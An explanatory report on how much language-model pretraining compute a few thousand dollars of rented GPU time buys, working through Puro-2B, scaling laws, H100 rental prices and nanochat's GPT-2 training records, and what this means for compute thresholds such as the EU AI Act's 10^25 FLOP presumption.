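# What a few thousand dollars of rented GPU time buys in language-model pretraining, and what it means for compute thresholds

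## Pretraining, training compute and compute thresholds

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text. Developers usually use most of its computing for pretraining, the first stage of training, which has become cheap enough for a university group to attempt. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui et al., 2026) describes a model with two billion parameters that was pretrained on consumer graphics cards for under $7,000 of computing time. The run took about 1.7 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that make up nearly all of a model's arithmetic. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to be in the riskiest class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, about 600 times as much as the Puro-2B run.

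A margin of 600 puts the group well outside that class, but it is a much weaker guide to what the group's model can do. The Act is meant to cover models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, and it uses training compute as a stand-in for them. If methods improve, a later team can reach the same level of capability with less compute than the first team needed. A small team might therefore stay far below the threshold and still build a model as capable as earlier ones that exceeded it.

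### Learning to predict text

A model's parameters are numbers in a fixed arrangement, and they start at random values. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of tokens in a text depends on its language and on how the software splits it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 22.9 billion tokens from 16.2 billion words of web text, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

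In each training step, the model reads a batch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program compares these predictions with the actual next tokens to compute the loss, which is low when the model gave those tokens high probabilities. The program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and adjusts all the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Pretraining consists almost entirely of repeating this step. Luo and colleagues used about 6.3 million tokens per step and 1.4 trillion in all, or about 220,000 steps. Grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming conventions all help to predict text, so the model learns some of each.

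The result is a base model, which can continue a document plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers add that behaviour in later stages. In fine-tuning, they train the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and developers reward those that a human rater approves or that pass an automatic check. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that fine-tuning uses around 1% as much compute as pretraining. The largest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. Those 2024 figures may be too low for current frontier models. The effect is larger than these shares suggest, since Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training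 compute.

### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run, not the number per second. The same run takes longer on a slower computer but uses the same training compute. For most language models, the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, are enough to estimate the total.

To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, or 2N per token, and engineers call it the forward pass. Learning from the token requires a backward pass, in which the software traces the error back through the model layer by layer. At each layer it has to compute how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, so that it can adjust them, and also how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can carry on to the layer before.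 As *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight model for writing code, explains, this double task makes the backward pass about twice as expensive as the forward pass. It adds 4N operations. The total is 6N per token, and over the whole training text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For two billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (2 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) = 1.68 × 10^22 FLOP, the figure at the head of this section.

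The formula leaves out some work, chiefly attention, the operations by which the model relates the tokens in a passage to one another. These operations grow with the length of the passage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignores them because they typically took less than 10% of the total for the models it covers. For Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021 trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76 × 10^23. The formula's result is about an eighth lower, which hardly matters when a training run is a factor of 600 away from a legal threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend the same formula for many language models and allow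 an error of 30%.

Since only the product of N and D counts, a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. In two of the guidelines' worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^23.

### Compute-optimal and overtrained models

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can spend it on a large model that reads little text or on a small model that reads a lot. The compute-optimal choice is the one that gives the lowest loss. To find it, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit the results to a formula:

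L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss a perfect predictor would still incur, because text is not completely predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text. With compute fixed, a larger N means a smaller D, so the best model balances the two penalties. The fitted exponents α and β are nearly equal. When they are exactly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives a ratio of 20 for α of about 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A. This is why the common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter at every scale.

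This overturned earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the difference in part to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the updates to the parameters shrink during training. The earlier team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which distorted the results of the shorter ones. To test their own rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher, a model four times larger. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task they measured. This is strong evidence for training smaller models on more text, but weaker evidence for the exact ratio, because they had only this one pair of comparable runs at large scale.

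Developers now often depart from the rule on purpose. Running a finished model takes about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes, so a model with half the parameters needs about half as much compute to run. For a model with many users, it is worth using extra compute in training to get a small model that performs well. Such a model is usually called overtrained, which doesn't imply a mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

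| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Unnamed example of the European Commission | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
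| Puro-2B | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 700 | 1.7 × 10^22 |

Puro-2B was trained on as many tokens as Chinchilla but has a thirty-fifth of the parameters, so its training took a thirty-fifth of the compute. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of that compute would have been to train a model of about 12 billion parameters on 240 billion tokens. Such a model should have reached a lower loss, but it would take six times as much compute per token to run.

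### Why loss is smooth and test scores are not

Loss falls predictably as training compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that it scales as compute to the power of −0.05 if the developer splits the compute well between model size and training text, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. They saw trends of this kind hold across more than six orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit the trend and predict the loss of a large one fairly well.

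Nobody uses a model for its loss, however. What people care about is whether it can do things, and they measure that with benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Four of these come up repeatedly in work on cheap models:

- MMLU consists of exam-style multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school chemistry to international law, on which random guessing scores 25%.
- GSM8K consists of arithmetic problems at the level of grade school.
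- MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions.
- HumanEval asks for short programs in the language Python, which the examiners run against automatic tests.

Scores on such tests may not improve as smoothly as the loss. One reason, according to Heim and Koessler, is that the tests often give credit only for a fully correct answer. If a problem takes ten steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The score rises steeply even though the underlying skill improves gradually. On a multiple-choice test, a model can also improve for a long time before its score rises much above the guessing level. On a few tasks, researchers have even seen scores fall as models grew, though in some of these cases scores rose again as models grew further.

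Compute alone does not determine the score either. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same training compute and scored 60.0% and 67.6% on MMLU. The choice of training text also matters. Developers can add more mathematics to the mix to improve a model's mathematics, as Luo and colleagues did in the second part of their run. Two models with the same loss on general text, or the same training compute, may therefore differ a good deal on any one test.

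### Why lawmakers chose compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or policy attaches duties to a model or its developer. Besides the presumption at 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as an indicative criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose AI, and a former US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The Puro-2B run used one sixth of the compute of the lowest threshold.

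Regulating models by their capabilities is difficult partly because no one can test a model before it exists, while some duties, such as guarding the parameters against theft, make sense only if they apply from the start. Training compute can be estimated earlier. A developer has to reserve chips and budget for a large run in advance, so it has a fair idea of N and D before the run begins, and the European Commission expects developers to make the estimate at that point. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a legal analysis, treats being able to pick out models easily beforehand, however imperfectly, as the main reason why laws use the measure. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want an international mechanism for halting large training runs, add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the dangers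 nobody has thought of.

Compute is also easy to measure. It combines the size of a model and the amount of its training text into a single number, which a developer can calculate from the design or from records of chip use. The company that rents out the chips can check this number without seeing the text or the design. By contrast, the European Commission judged it infeasible to list precisely the capabilities that make a model general-purpose.

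Compute thresholds make sense only if compute is related to risk. Heim and Koessler describe the relationship as a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look, and that the safeguards for each model should depend on what that closer look finds.

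Compute thresholds also appealed because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding salaries and experiments. They assumed a 2024 rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip, and considered that price optimistic. A threshold in that range exempts students and start-ups and applies to firms that can afford to comply. It is also hard to evade, because a developer who trains with less compute and changes nothing else gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler stated that this holds only for a given architecture and training method. They expected better algorithms to weaken the link between a fixed threshold and capability over time, and cheaper computing to bring smaller developers over the threshold.

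## How a rental budget turns into training compute

Cloud providers charge for graphics processors (GPUs) by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU rented for one hour. The hourly price, the GPU's peak speed, and its utilisation (the share of peak speed that the training program reaches) determine how much training compute a dollar buys.

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price per hour

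Peak speed depends on the number format. An Nvidia H100 can do 989.5 trillion operations a second (TFLOP/s) in BF16, a 16-bit format, and twice as many in FP8, a less exact 8-bit format. The listed speed also depends on which operations are counted. Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr* lists about 420 TFLOP/s of 16-bit speed for the RTX 5090, the consumer card on which Puro-2B was trained. Luo and colleagues list 209.5, because they count only dense matrix operations that keep their running sums in 32 bits. Using Runpod's figure in the formula instead of theirs would halve the predicted training time.

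Utilisation is harder to know in advance. Chips spend part of every training step waiting for data from memory or other chips, and how long they wait depends on the software. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed the training of several models on one to eight GPUs. With default settings, the Pythia language models took about six times as long as the specification sheets implied. Compiled code, faster versions of standard operations and a search through memory-saving settings then made training 4.3 times faster on average.

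Utilisation also varies a good deal among large runs. YuLan-Mini, with 2.4 billion parameters, had a reported utilisation of 52%. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters and about 11 trillion training tokens, took 221,184 H100-hours, or only about 25% utilisation by the 6ND formula. A planning figure of 40% lies between the two.

At 40% utilisation, an H100 does 396 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or 1.42 × 10^18 an hour. At the reference price of $3.25 an hour used by Luo and colleagues, a dollar buys about 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP.

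| Budget | H100-hours | Training compute, in FLOP | Compute-optimal parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 308 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 1.9 billion | 38 billion |
| $5,000 | 1,538 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 4.3 billion | 85 billion |
| $10,000 | 3,077 | 4.4 × 10^21 | 6.0 billion | 121 billion |

These model sizes follow the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Compute then grows with the square of the model's size, so ten times the money buys a model only about three times as large. The $10,000 run would take 16 days on a machine with eight H100s. A team that wanted a small, overtrained model could instead use the $10,000 to train a two-billion-parameter model on 365 billion tokens, about a quarter of the text used for Puro-2B.

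### Rental prices in late 2026

The reference price of $3.25 is close to the middle of the market. Narahari (2026) compared offers on September 12, 2026, found H100s for about $2 to $12 an hour, and cites a median of about $3.39. Established cloud companies tend to charge more. On October 1, the cloud provider Nebius raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 (Asianet Newsable, *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*). Amazon Web Services charged $5.97 for capacity that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

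| Price per H100-hour | FLOP per dollar | $1,000 buys | $5,000 buys | $10,000 buys | Compute-optimal model for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.39 | 4.2 × 10^17 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 2.1 × 10^21 | 4.2 × 10^21 | 5.9 billion parameters |
| $4.50 | 3.2 × 10^17 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 5.1 billion parameters |
| $5.97 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 4.5 billion parameters |

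All rows assume 40% utilisation. The choice of provider changes the compute by a factor of almost two, but it changes the size of the best model by only about a third.

Two kinds of offer are much cheaper. One is preemptible capacity, which the provider can take back when other customers want it. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists preemptible H100s from $0.79 an hour, or 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar if a run could keep them at that price. The other is capacity in China. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports that a buyer in Beijing bid 88,000 yuan a month per unit on October 12. The report also converts another Nvidia chip's monthly price into a price per card, which implies eight cards per unit and would put the bid at about $2.24 per H100-hour.

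A listed price does not guarantee that the chips are available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in 2026 that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online up to August or September of that year. Rents have also risen with demand. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the data firm Ornn showing a 35% rise for the H100 in 2026. The same budget would have bought noticeably less training by the autumn than in January.

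### The $0.31 GPU-hour behind Puro-2B

Luo and colleagues put the cost of 1.68 × 10^22 FLOP at $6,891, or 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. That is 5.6 times as much compute per dollar as the rented H100 provides at $3.25 an hour and 40% utilisation. Each of their cards did about half as much work per hour as that H100, but they priced it at $0.31 an hour, less than a tenth of the H100's price.

The $0.31 is what Luo and colleagues calculate for machines they own, not a public rental price. They spread the cost of the hardware and its electricity over five years, which comes to about 12,000 yuan ($1,763) a month for eight cards. Matching that rate requires buying the machines up front and keeping them busy for all five years, because idle time raises the cost of each hour used. Owning can still be much cheaper than renting for a laboratory with steady work. Khandelwal and colleagues put the purchase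 price of a machine with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, at under $200,000 in 2024. Reserving a comparable machine from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

Puro-2B's rate of $0.31 an hour, or 2.08 yuan, is plausible as a local price in China. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that an RTX 4090, the card one generation older, rents for 1.92 yuan an hour on a rental platform and 1.2 yuan inside a university.

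The same report includes a price that allows a rough comparison between owned cards and owned H100s. A seller asked 3.4 million yuan, about $500,000, for a complete H100 machine. If the machine holds eight H100s, as such machines usually do, the purchase price is about $1.43 per GPU-hour over five years, before electricity. An owned H100 would then deliver 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar at 40% utilisation, or 1.7 × 10^18 at 70%. Puro-2B's cards still deliver more compute per dollar, but by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 rather than 5.6. These factors are imprecise because, as Shanghai Metals Market warns, one quotation doesn't establish a market price. Even so, a large part of the gap seems to come from comparing owned hardware with rented hardware, and only the rest from using consumer cards.

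Luo and colleagues report two main runs, one of 14,262 GPU-hours for about $4,400 and one of 22,514 GPU-hours for about $6,900. The table reprices both at the rental rates a team without its own machines would have to pay. The H100 rows are based on each run's training compute, 1.1 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, divided by the number of FLOP an H100 performs in an hour.

| Basis of the price | Smaller run | Larger run |
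|---|---|---|
| Own RTX 5090s at $0.31 an hour | $4,400 | $6,900 |
| RTX 5090s rented at $0.69 | $9,800 | $15,500 |
| RTX 5090s rented at $1.39 | $19,800 | $31,300 |
| H100s at $3.25, BF16, 70% utilisation | $14,400 | $21,900 |
| H100s at $3.25, FP8, estimated | $10,600 | $16,100 |
| H100s at $3.25, BF16, 40% utilisation | $25,200 | $38,300 |
| H100s at $4.50, BF16, 40% utilisation | $34,800 | $53,100 |

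The 70% utilisation figure comes from Luo and colleagues, who assumed it when estimating the cost of other developers' models from token counts. They describe it as ideal and their estimates as lower bounds in most cases. The estimates of about $14,000 and $22,000 for rerunning the two recipes on rented H100s are therefore optimistic, and a team of average skill should expect to pay more.

The FP8 row is an estimate. Luo and colleagues found that FP8 made training 1.36 times as fast as BF16 on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the estimate is based on assuming the same gain on an H100. The gain is well short of the doubling in peak speed because only 72% of the operations in their recipe ran in FP8. Even if those operations took half the time, the whole run would be only 1.56 times as fast. FP8 also raised the loss slightly, and Luo and colleagues calculate that matching a BF16 model takes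 about 2% more compute in FP8.

The two rental prices for the RTX 5090 come from Runpod, which charges $0.69 an hour in its "community cloud" and $1.39 in its "secure cloud". TechRadar's *You can now rent a $3000 Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU* found lower prices, from $0.25 an hour at SaladCloud and about $0.32 at Vast.ai. At $0.32, the larger run would cost around $7,200, nearly the same as on the researchers' own machines. But SaladCloud is a decentralised network of tens of thousands of consumer and data-centre GPUs, and a pretraining run needs its cards close together with a fast network between them. The rows for rented RTX 5090s are calculated as if the rented cards would train as fast as the ones Luo and colleagues set up themselves.

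Only the table's prices for owned cards and for the smaller run at $0.69 are under $10,000. Luo and colleagues mostly price competing models at rental rates for data-centre chips, so part of the cost advantage they report comes from how the models were priced.

### What limits cheap hardware

During training, a GPU has to hold the model's parameters, the calculated adjustments to them, the optimiser's record of earlier adjustments, and intermediate results that the backward pass will need. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, and an H100 has 80 GB. When the data do not fit, the software can divide them among several GPUs, move some to the computer's ordinary memory, or discard intermediate results and recalculate them, but each of these takes time.

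Khandelwal and colleagues compared the RTX 3090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory, with the 80 GB version of the A100. Based on their measurements, training a model with one billion parameters on eight GPUs would take 30 days on the consumer cards and 9 days on the A100s. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 1,250 days and 77 days. The consumer cards were about 3 times slower on the small model and 16 times slower on the larger one. In 2024 an RTX 3090 cost $1,300 and an A100 cost $19,000, about 15 times as much, so at 6.9 billion parameters the consumer card's lower price no longer made up for its slower speed.

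The links between chips set a second limit. Usually, each GPU (or small group of GPUs) works on a different part of the batch, and they combine their results before the next step. Data-centre chips have fast direct connections for this, with a bandwidth of 900 GB a second on the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The RTX 5090 has only its standard slot, at 128 GB a second, and Nvidia's driver prevents cards from exchanging data directly through it. Luo and colleagues modified the driver, which raised the one-way rate from 31.5 to 56 GB a second on their machines. A further change let cards communicate directly across machines, which more than doubled the speed at which 24 cards could combine their results. The team also bought a fast network and split the model in a way that needed little communication.

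Communication slowed each card more as the cluster grew. The first phase of training ran on 24 cards at 238 TFLOP/s per card, and the second ran on 96 cards at 192 TFLOP/s per card, which is 19% lower. The reported utilisation of 73% applies to the first phase and assumes a peak of 327 TFLOP/s, which allows for the mixture of FP8 and BF16 operations. By the same measure, the second phase reached about 59%.

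Licence terms add legal and practical uncertainty. Luo and colleagues say that restrictions in Nvidia's licence have kept the RTX 5090 from becoming widely available for public rental. They also cite the licence as their reason for withholding details of the change they made for communication across machines. Runpod does rent the card openly, but a customer there might not be able to alter the driver or choose the network, and would then get less compute per hour than the repricing assumes. The recipe also runs on Nvidia's unmodified driver, but with slower communication.

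Preemptible rentals are cheap because the provider can take back a machine in the middle of a run. When that happens, the other machines usually have to stop too, because every step needs results from all of them. The team then restarts from its last saved copy and loses the work done since. Saving more often reduces that loss but takes time from training. Nebius also notes that its preemptible rates may vary as often as every 15 minutes. Preemptible rentals therefore suit small experiments that fit on one machine better than a run on dozens of machines for several weeks.

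### The final run and the work before it

All the prices so far are final-run costs: what it costs in GPU time to run a finished recipe once. Luo and colleagues start counting only when the training data are ready. Their figure leaves out:

- collecting, filtering and preparing the text;
- small trial models for choosing the data, and experiments for choosing the training method;
- failed and exploratory runs;
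- fine-tuning, evaluation, and averaging several saved versions of the model into the final one;
- salaries;
- ordinary processors, storage and networking, along with taxes and other costs of ownership that the hourly rate does not cover.

They don't publish the ratio of total development compute to final-run compute, but their appendices describe enough of the other runs to calculate a lower bound. They trained five versions of the second phase on randomly shuffled text, all starting from the same first phase and ranging in length from 60 billion to 961 billion tokens. Together, these versions used 1.86 trillion tokens, or 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the final run. About 40 smaller models, trained to choose optimiser settings and to compare optimisers and number formats, add about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP.

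Together, these experiments took about 1.4 times the compute of the final run. That brings the documented total to at least 2.4 times the final run, or about $17,000 at the researchers' hourly rate. A team that only wanted the finished model could have skipped some of this work, since the five versions were trained partly to measure how scores rise with spending. But the total omits failed runs and the trial models used to choose the data, so this project's true ratio must be higher. Other teams' ratios could be very different.

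A team that copies a published recipe avoids much of this expense. The cost of the final run is then a reasonable estimate of its computing bill, provided the recipe works on its machines. For a team trying to develop a better recipe, the final run is only part of the bill.

### What it costs to reach a threshold

The same conversion gives the price of reaching the two European thresholds, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and the former US one of 10^26.

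| Training compute | Puro-2B's accounts | H100s at $3.25, 40% utilisation | H100s at $4.50, 40% utilisation | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $41,000 | $230,000 | $320,000 | about 32 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $4.1 million | $23 million | $32 million | about 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $41 million | $230 million | $320 million | about 32,000 |

A group with its own cards could realistically train a model with 10^23 FLOP at the cheap rate. The 96 cards used in Puro-2B's second phase would need about two months, and the model could be small enough to fit in their memory if the team trained it on enough text. At that rate the run would cost $41,000, which is still several times the budgets considered here, and a team that had to rent H100s would pay more than five times as much.

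The cheap rate is no longer realistic at 10^25 FLOP. Even at the Puro-2B run's average speed per card, a run of that size would need about 6,200 RTX 5090s for 90 days, and speed per card had already fallen by a fifth between 24 and 96 cards. A compute-optimal model would have almost 290 billion parameters, about 145 times as many as Puro-2B. Luo and colleagues say that a larger model would need a different design for memory and communication, and they do not claim that their results extend to larger models. A cluster of that size also needs a large network, spare machines and staff to replace failing parts, and the $0.31 doesn't cover any of these.

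The estimates in the H100 columns could be too high or too low. Large customers can negotiate prices, and Nebius, for example, offers discounts on big clusters reserved for several months. Training in FP8 would lower the cost further. But keeping thousands of chips at 40% utilisation is difficult, and SmolLM3's training run reached only about 25% on 384 H100s. At 25% utilisation and $3.25 per GPU-hour, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $36 million.

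The $23 million in the table is more than three times Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate for the same amount of compute. They used a lower rental price, which accounts for a factor of about 1.8. Their result also implies a higher speed of 710 TFLOP/s per chip, or 72% of the H100's peak in BF16, which accounts for another factor of about 1.8.

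## What runs costing $50 to $4,000 have produced

Individuals and small groups have published results from training runs that cost less than a laptop. The best-documented series starts from GPT-2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that OpenAI trained in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calculated that GPT-2's training run would have cost about $43,000 at the rental prices of the time, based on 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 accelerators at $8 an hour each (quoted in Willison, 2026).

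Karpathy also maintains *nanochat* (2025), a free program that trains a small language model and turns it into a chatbot on one machine with eight H100s. Its public leaderboard tracks the shortest time needed to match GPT-2. He set the first record in January 2026 with a run that took 3.04 hours and cost about $73.

### The price of matching GPT-2

A model counts as matching GPT-2 if it beats GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE. This measure comes from DCLM, a project for comparing training datasets, and averages results from 22 tests in areas such as school science, common sense and reading comprehension. Each result is first rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On a four-choice test, for example, 44% correct becomes about 0.25.

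| Date | Main change | Hours on eight H100s | Cost at $24 an hour | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2026 | 24-layer starting point | 3.04 | $73 | 0.2585 |
| February 2 | FP8 arithmetic, 26 layers | 2.91 | $70 | 0.2578 |
| February 5 | Batch of 1 million tokens | 2.76 | $66 | 0.2602 |
| March 4 | ClimbMix dataset | 2.02 | $48 | 0.2571 |
| March 9 | First round of changes by an AI agent | 1.80 | $43 | 0.2690 |
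| March 14 | Second round | 1.65 | $40 | 0.2626 |

Nanochat sets a model's width, learning rates and amount of training text from the number of layers, which the user chooses. Matching GPT-2 takes between 24 and 26 layers, so for the first entry Karpathy trained a 24-layer model on slightly more text than is compute-optimal, about 8.8 billion tokens. Mintlify's copy of the documentation lists the training compute as 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, which implies 50% utilisation, higher than the 40% planning figure.

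For the February 2 entry, Karpathy switched to FP8 and to a 26-layer model, which he stopped training early. FP8 made each step faster but slightly less effective, and the net saving was 4%. Three days later he doubled the batch size, because he had tuned the old one on 12-layer models and deeper models do better with larger batches. That saved another 5%, a little over half of which came from needing 3% less text to pass GPT-2.

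Changing the training text brought the largest gain. nanochat launched with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. In March Karpathy and another contributor replaced it with ClimbMix, a mixture published by Nvidia, which cut training time by 27%. The resulting model beat GPT-2's CORE score by only 0.0006. CORE is noisy, according to the documentation, so a repeat of the same run might score below GPT-2.

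An AI agent found the changes behind the last two entries. In *Nanochat*, the developer programmerraja identifies the agent as Anthropic's Claude and reports that the first round took about two days. The agent tried its ideas on 12-layer models, which train in about five minutes, and the improvements carried over to 24-layer models. One change in the second round mixed information about the previous token into the model's representation of the current one. The models in both entries beat GPT-2 by a clearer margin, according to the scores in Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*. RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), a summary generated on June 21, still gave 1.65 hours as the latest record.

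Like the Puro-2B figures, these costs cover only the final run. The agent's first search reduced the cost of a run by $5, but the search itself cost about $1,150 if it kept an eight-H100 machine busy for two days. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes another automated search, which raised the CORE score of a 12-layer nanochat model from 0.162 to 0.224. The agents made the attention operations faster and used the time saved to train on more text, which produced the largest single gain.

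### A 600-fold fall in seven years

The January run cost $73, about a six-hundredth of the $43,000 that GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. The cost therefore fell by an average factor of 2.5 each year. Measured to the March record instead, it fell by a factor of about 1,100 in total and 2.7 each year.

Most of the drop in cost comes from needing fewer hours, about 24 instead of 5,376. The hourly price fell much less, from $8 for an accelerator in 2019 to about $3 for an H100 in Karpathy's calculation. Faster chips, better training methods and better text all reduced the hours needed. The comparison also somewhat favors the recent runs. Leaderboard contributors keep whatever helps a model pass CORE, but OpenAI could not have aimed for it in 2019 because it did not exist yet.

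The cost has also fallen unevenly. In 2024 Karpathy was working on llm.c, a compact training program written mostly in C. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reports that it could train the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens using eight A100s. That year Karpathy put the cost of reproducing the full-sized GPT-2 with llm.c at $672. According to Willison's *nanochat*, when Karpathy released nanochat in October 2025, it took 12 hours to train a model that slightly outperformed GPT-2, or almost $290 at $24 an hour. By March 2026 this cost $40.

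Many of the nanochat improvements came from a similar contest to train the 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR cautions that training at this size is probably very different from training models with more than 100 billion parameters.

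The low prices also depend on having a suitable machine. *nanochat d24 base champion* describes an attempt to train a nanochat model on a consumer card with 12 GB of memory. The model reached a CORE score of about 0.15, or 59% of GPT-2's. Its developer then trained it for another 133 GPU-hours, and the loss on held-out text rose slightly. At the same speed, the earlier training would have taken about 530 hours, or three weeks.

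### What $100 to $200 buys

The original nanochat chatbot has 561 million parameters and took about four hours and $100 to train, including fine-tuning on conversations and test questions. When Willison asked it about dogs, the reply was grammatical, friendly and on topic, but it presented the chatbot as a vet who had worked with more than 1,000 dogs. It said, "As a veterinary doctor, I've had the privilege of helping many pet owners". Karpathy compares talking to a model of this size to talking to a kindergartener.

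These models can do well on narrow tasks they have been trained on. *nanochat-d24* (2026) describes a version with 1.38 billion parameters that a developer trained on a single RTX 5090. On a test of spelling words and counting letters, the model scored 0% before fine-tuning, 80% after fine-tuning on examples, and 87% after reinforcement learning. On the grade-school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, it went from 0% to 10% and then to only 16.5% over the same stages.

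A group of volunteers trained NanoColibri, a mixture-of-experts model, for about $200. Many layers in such a model contain alternative blocks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. NanoColibri has 2.7 billion parameters but uses only 341 million for any one token. This reduces the computation needed for training and use, although the machine still has to store all the parameters.

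*Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes how the volunteers took turns training the model. Each one reserved it, downloaded its current state, trained it for a while on a single rented GPU and uploaded the result for the next person. Reservations expired unless the training machine kept renewing them, so a lost connection could not block the project. The whole run used about 90 H100-hours and 5.4 billion tokens and cost $180 to $260.

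The project also produced a practical lesson about routers. NanoColibri's router selects two experts per token in training, even though the finished model can run with one. If it selected only one in training, the program would always scale that expert's weight to the same value, so changing the router's scores for the experts would have almost no effect on the loss. The router would stay close to its random starting point.

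The volunteers compared NanoColibri with an early version of Pythia-410M and the finished Cerebras-GPT-256M, two conventional models trained on similar amounts of text. NanoColibri scored higher than both on five of seven tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it got 43.4%, against 41.3% and 41.0%. Two of the five wins mean little because they came on four-choice tests where NanoColibri got only about 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison with Pythia is also uneven, as the volunteers point out, because that version was only about 2% of the way through its planned training.

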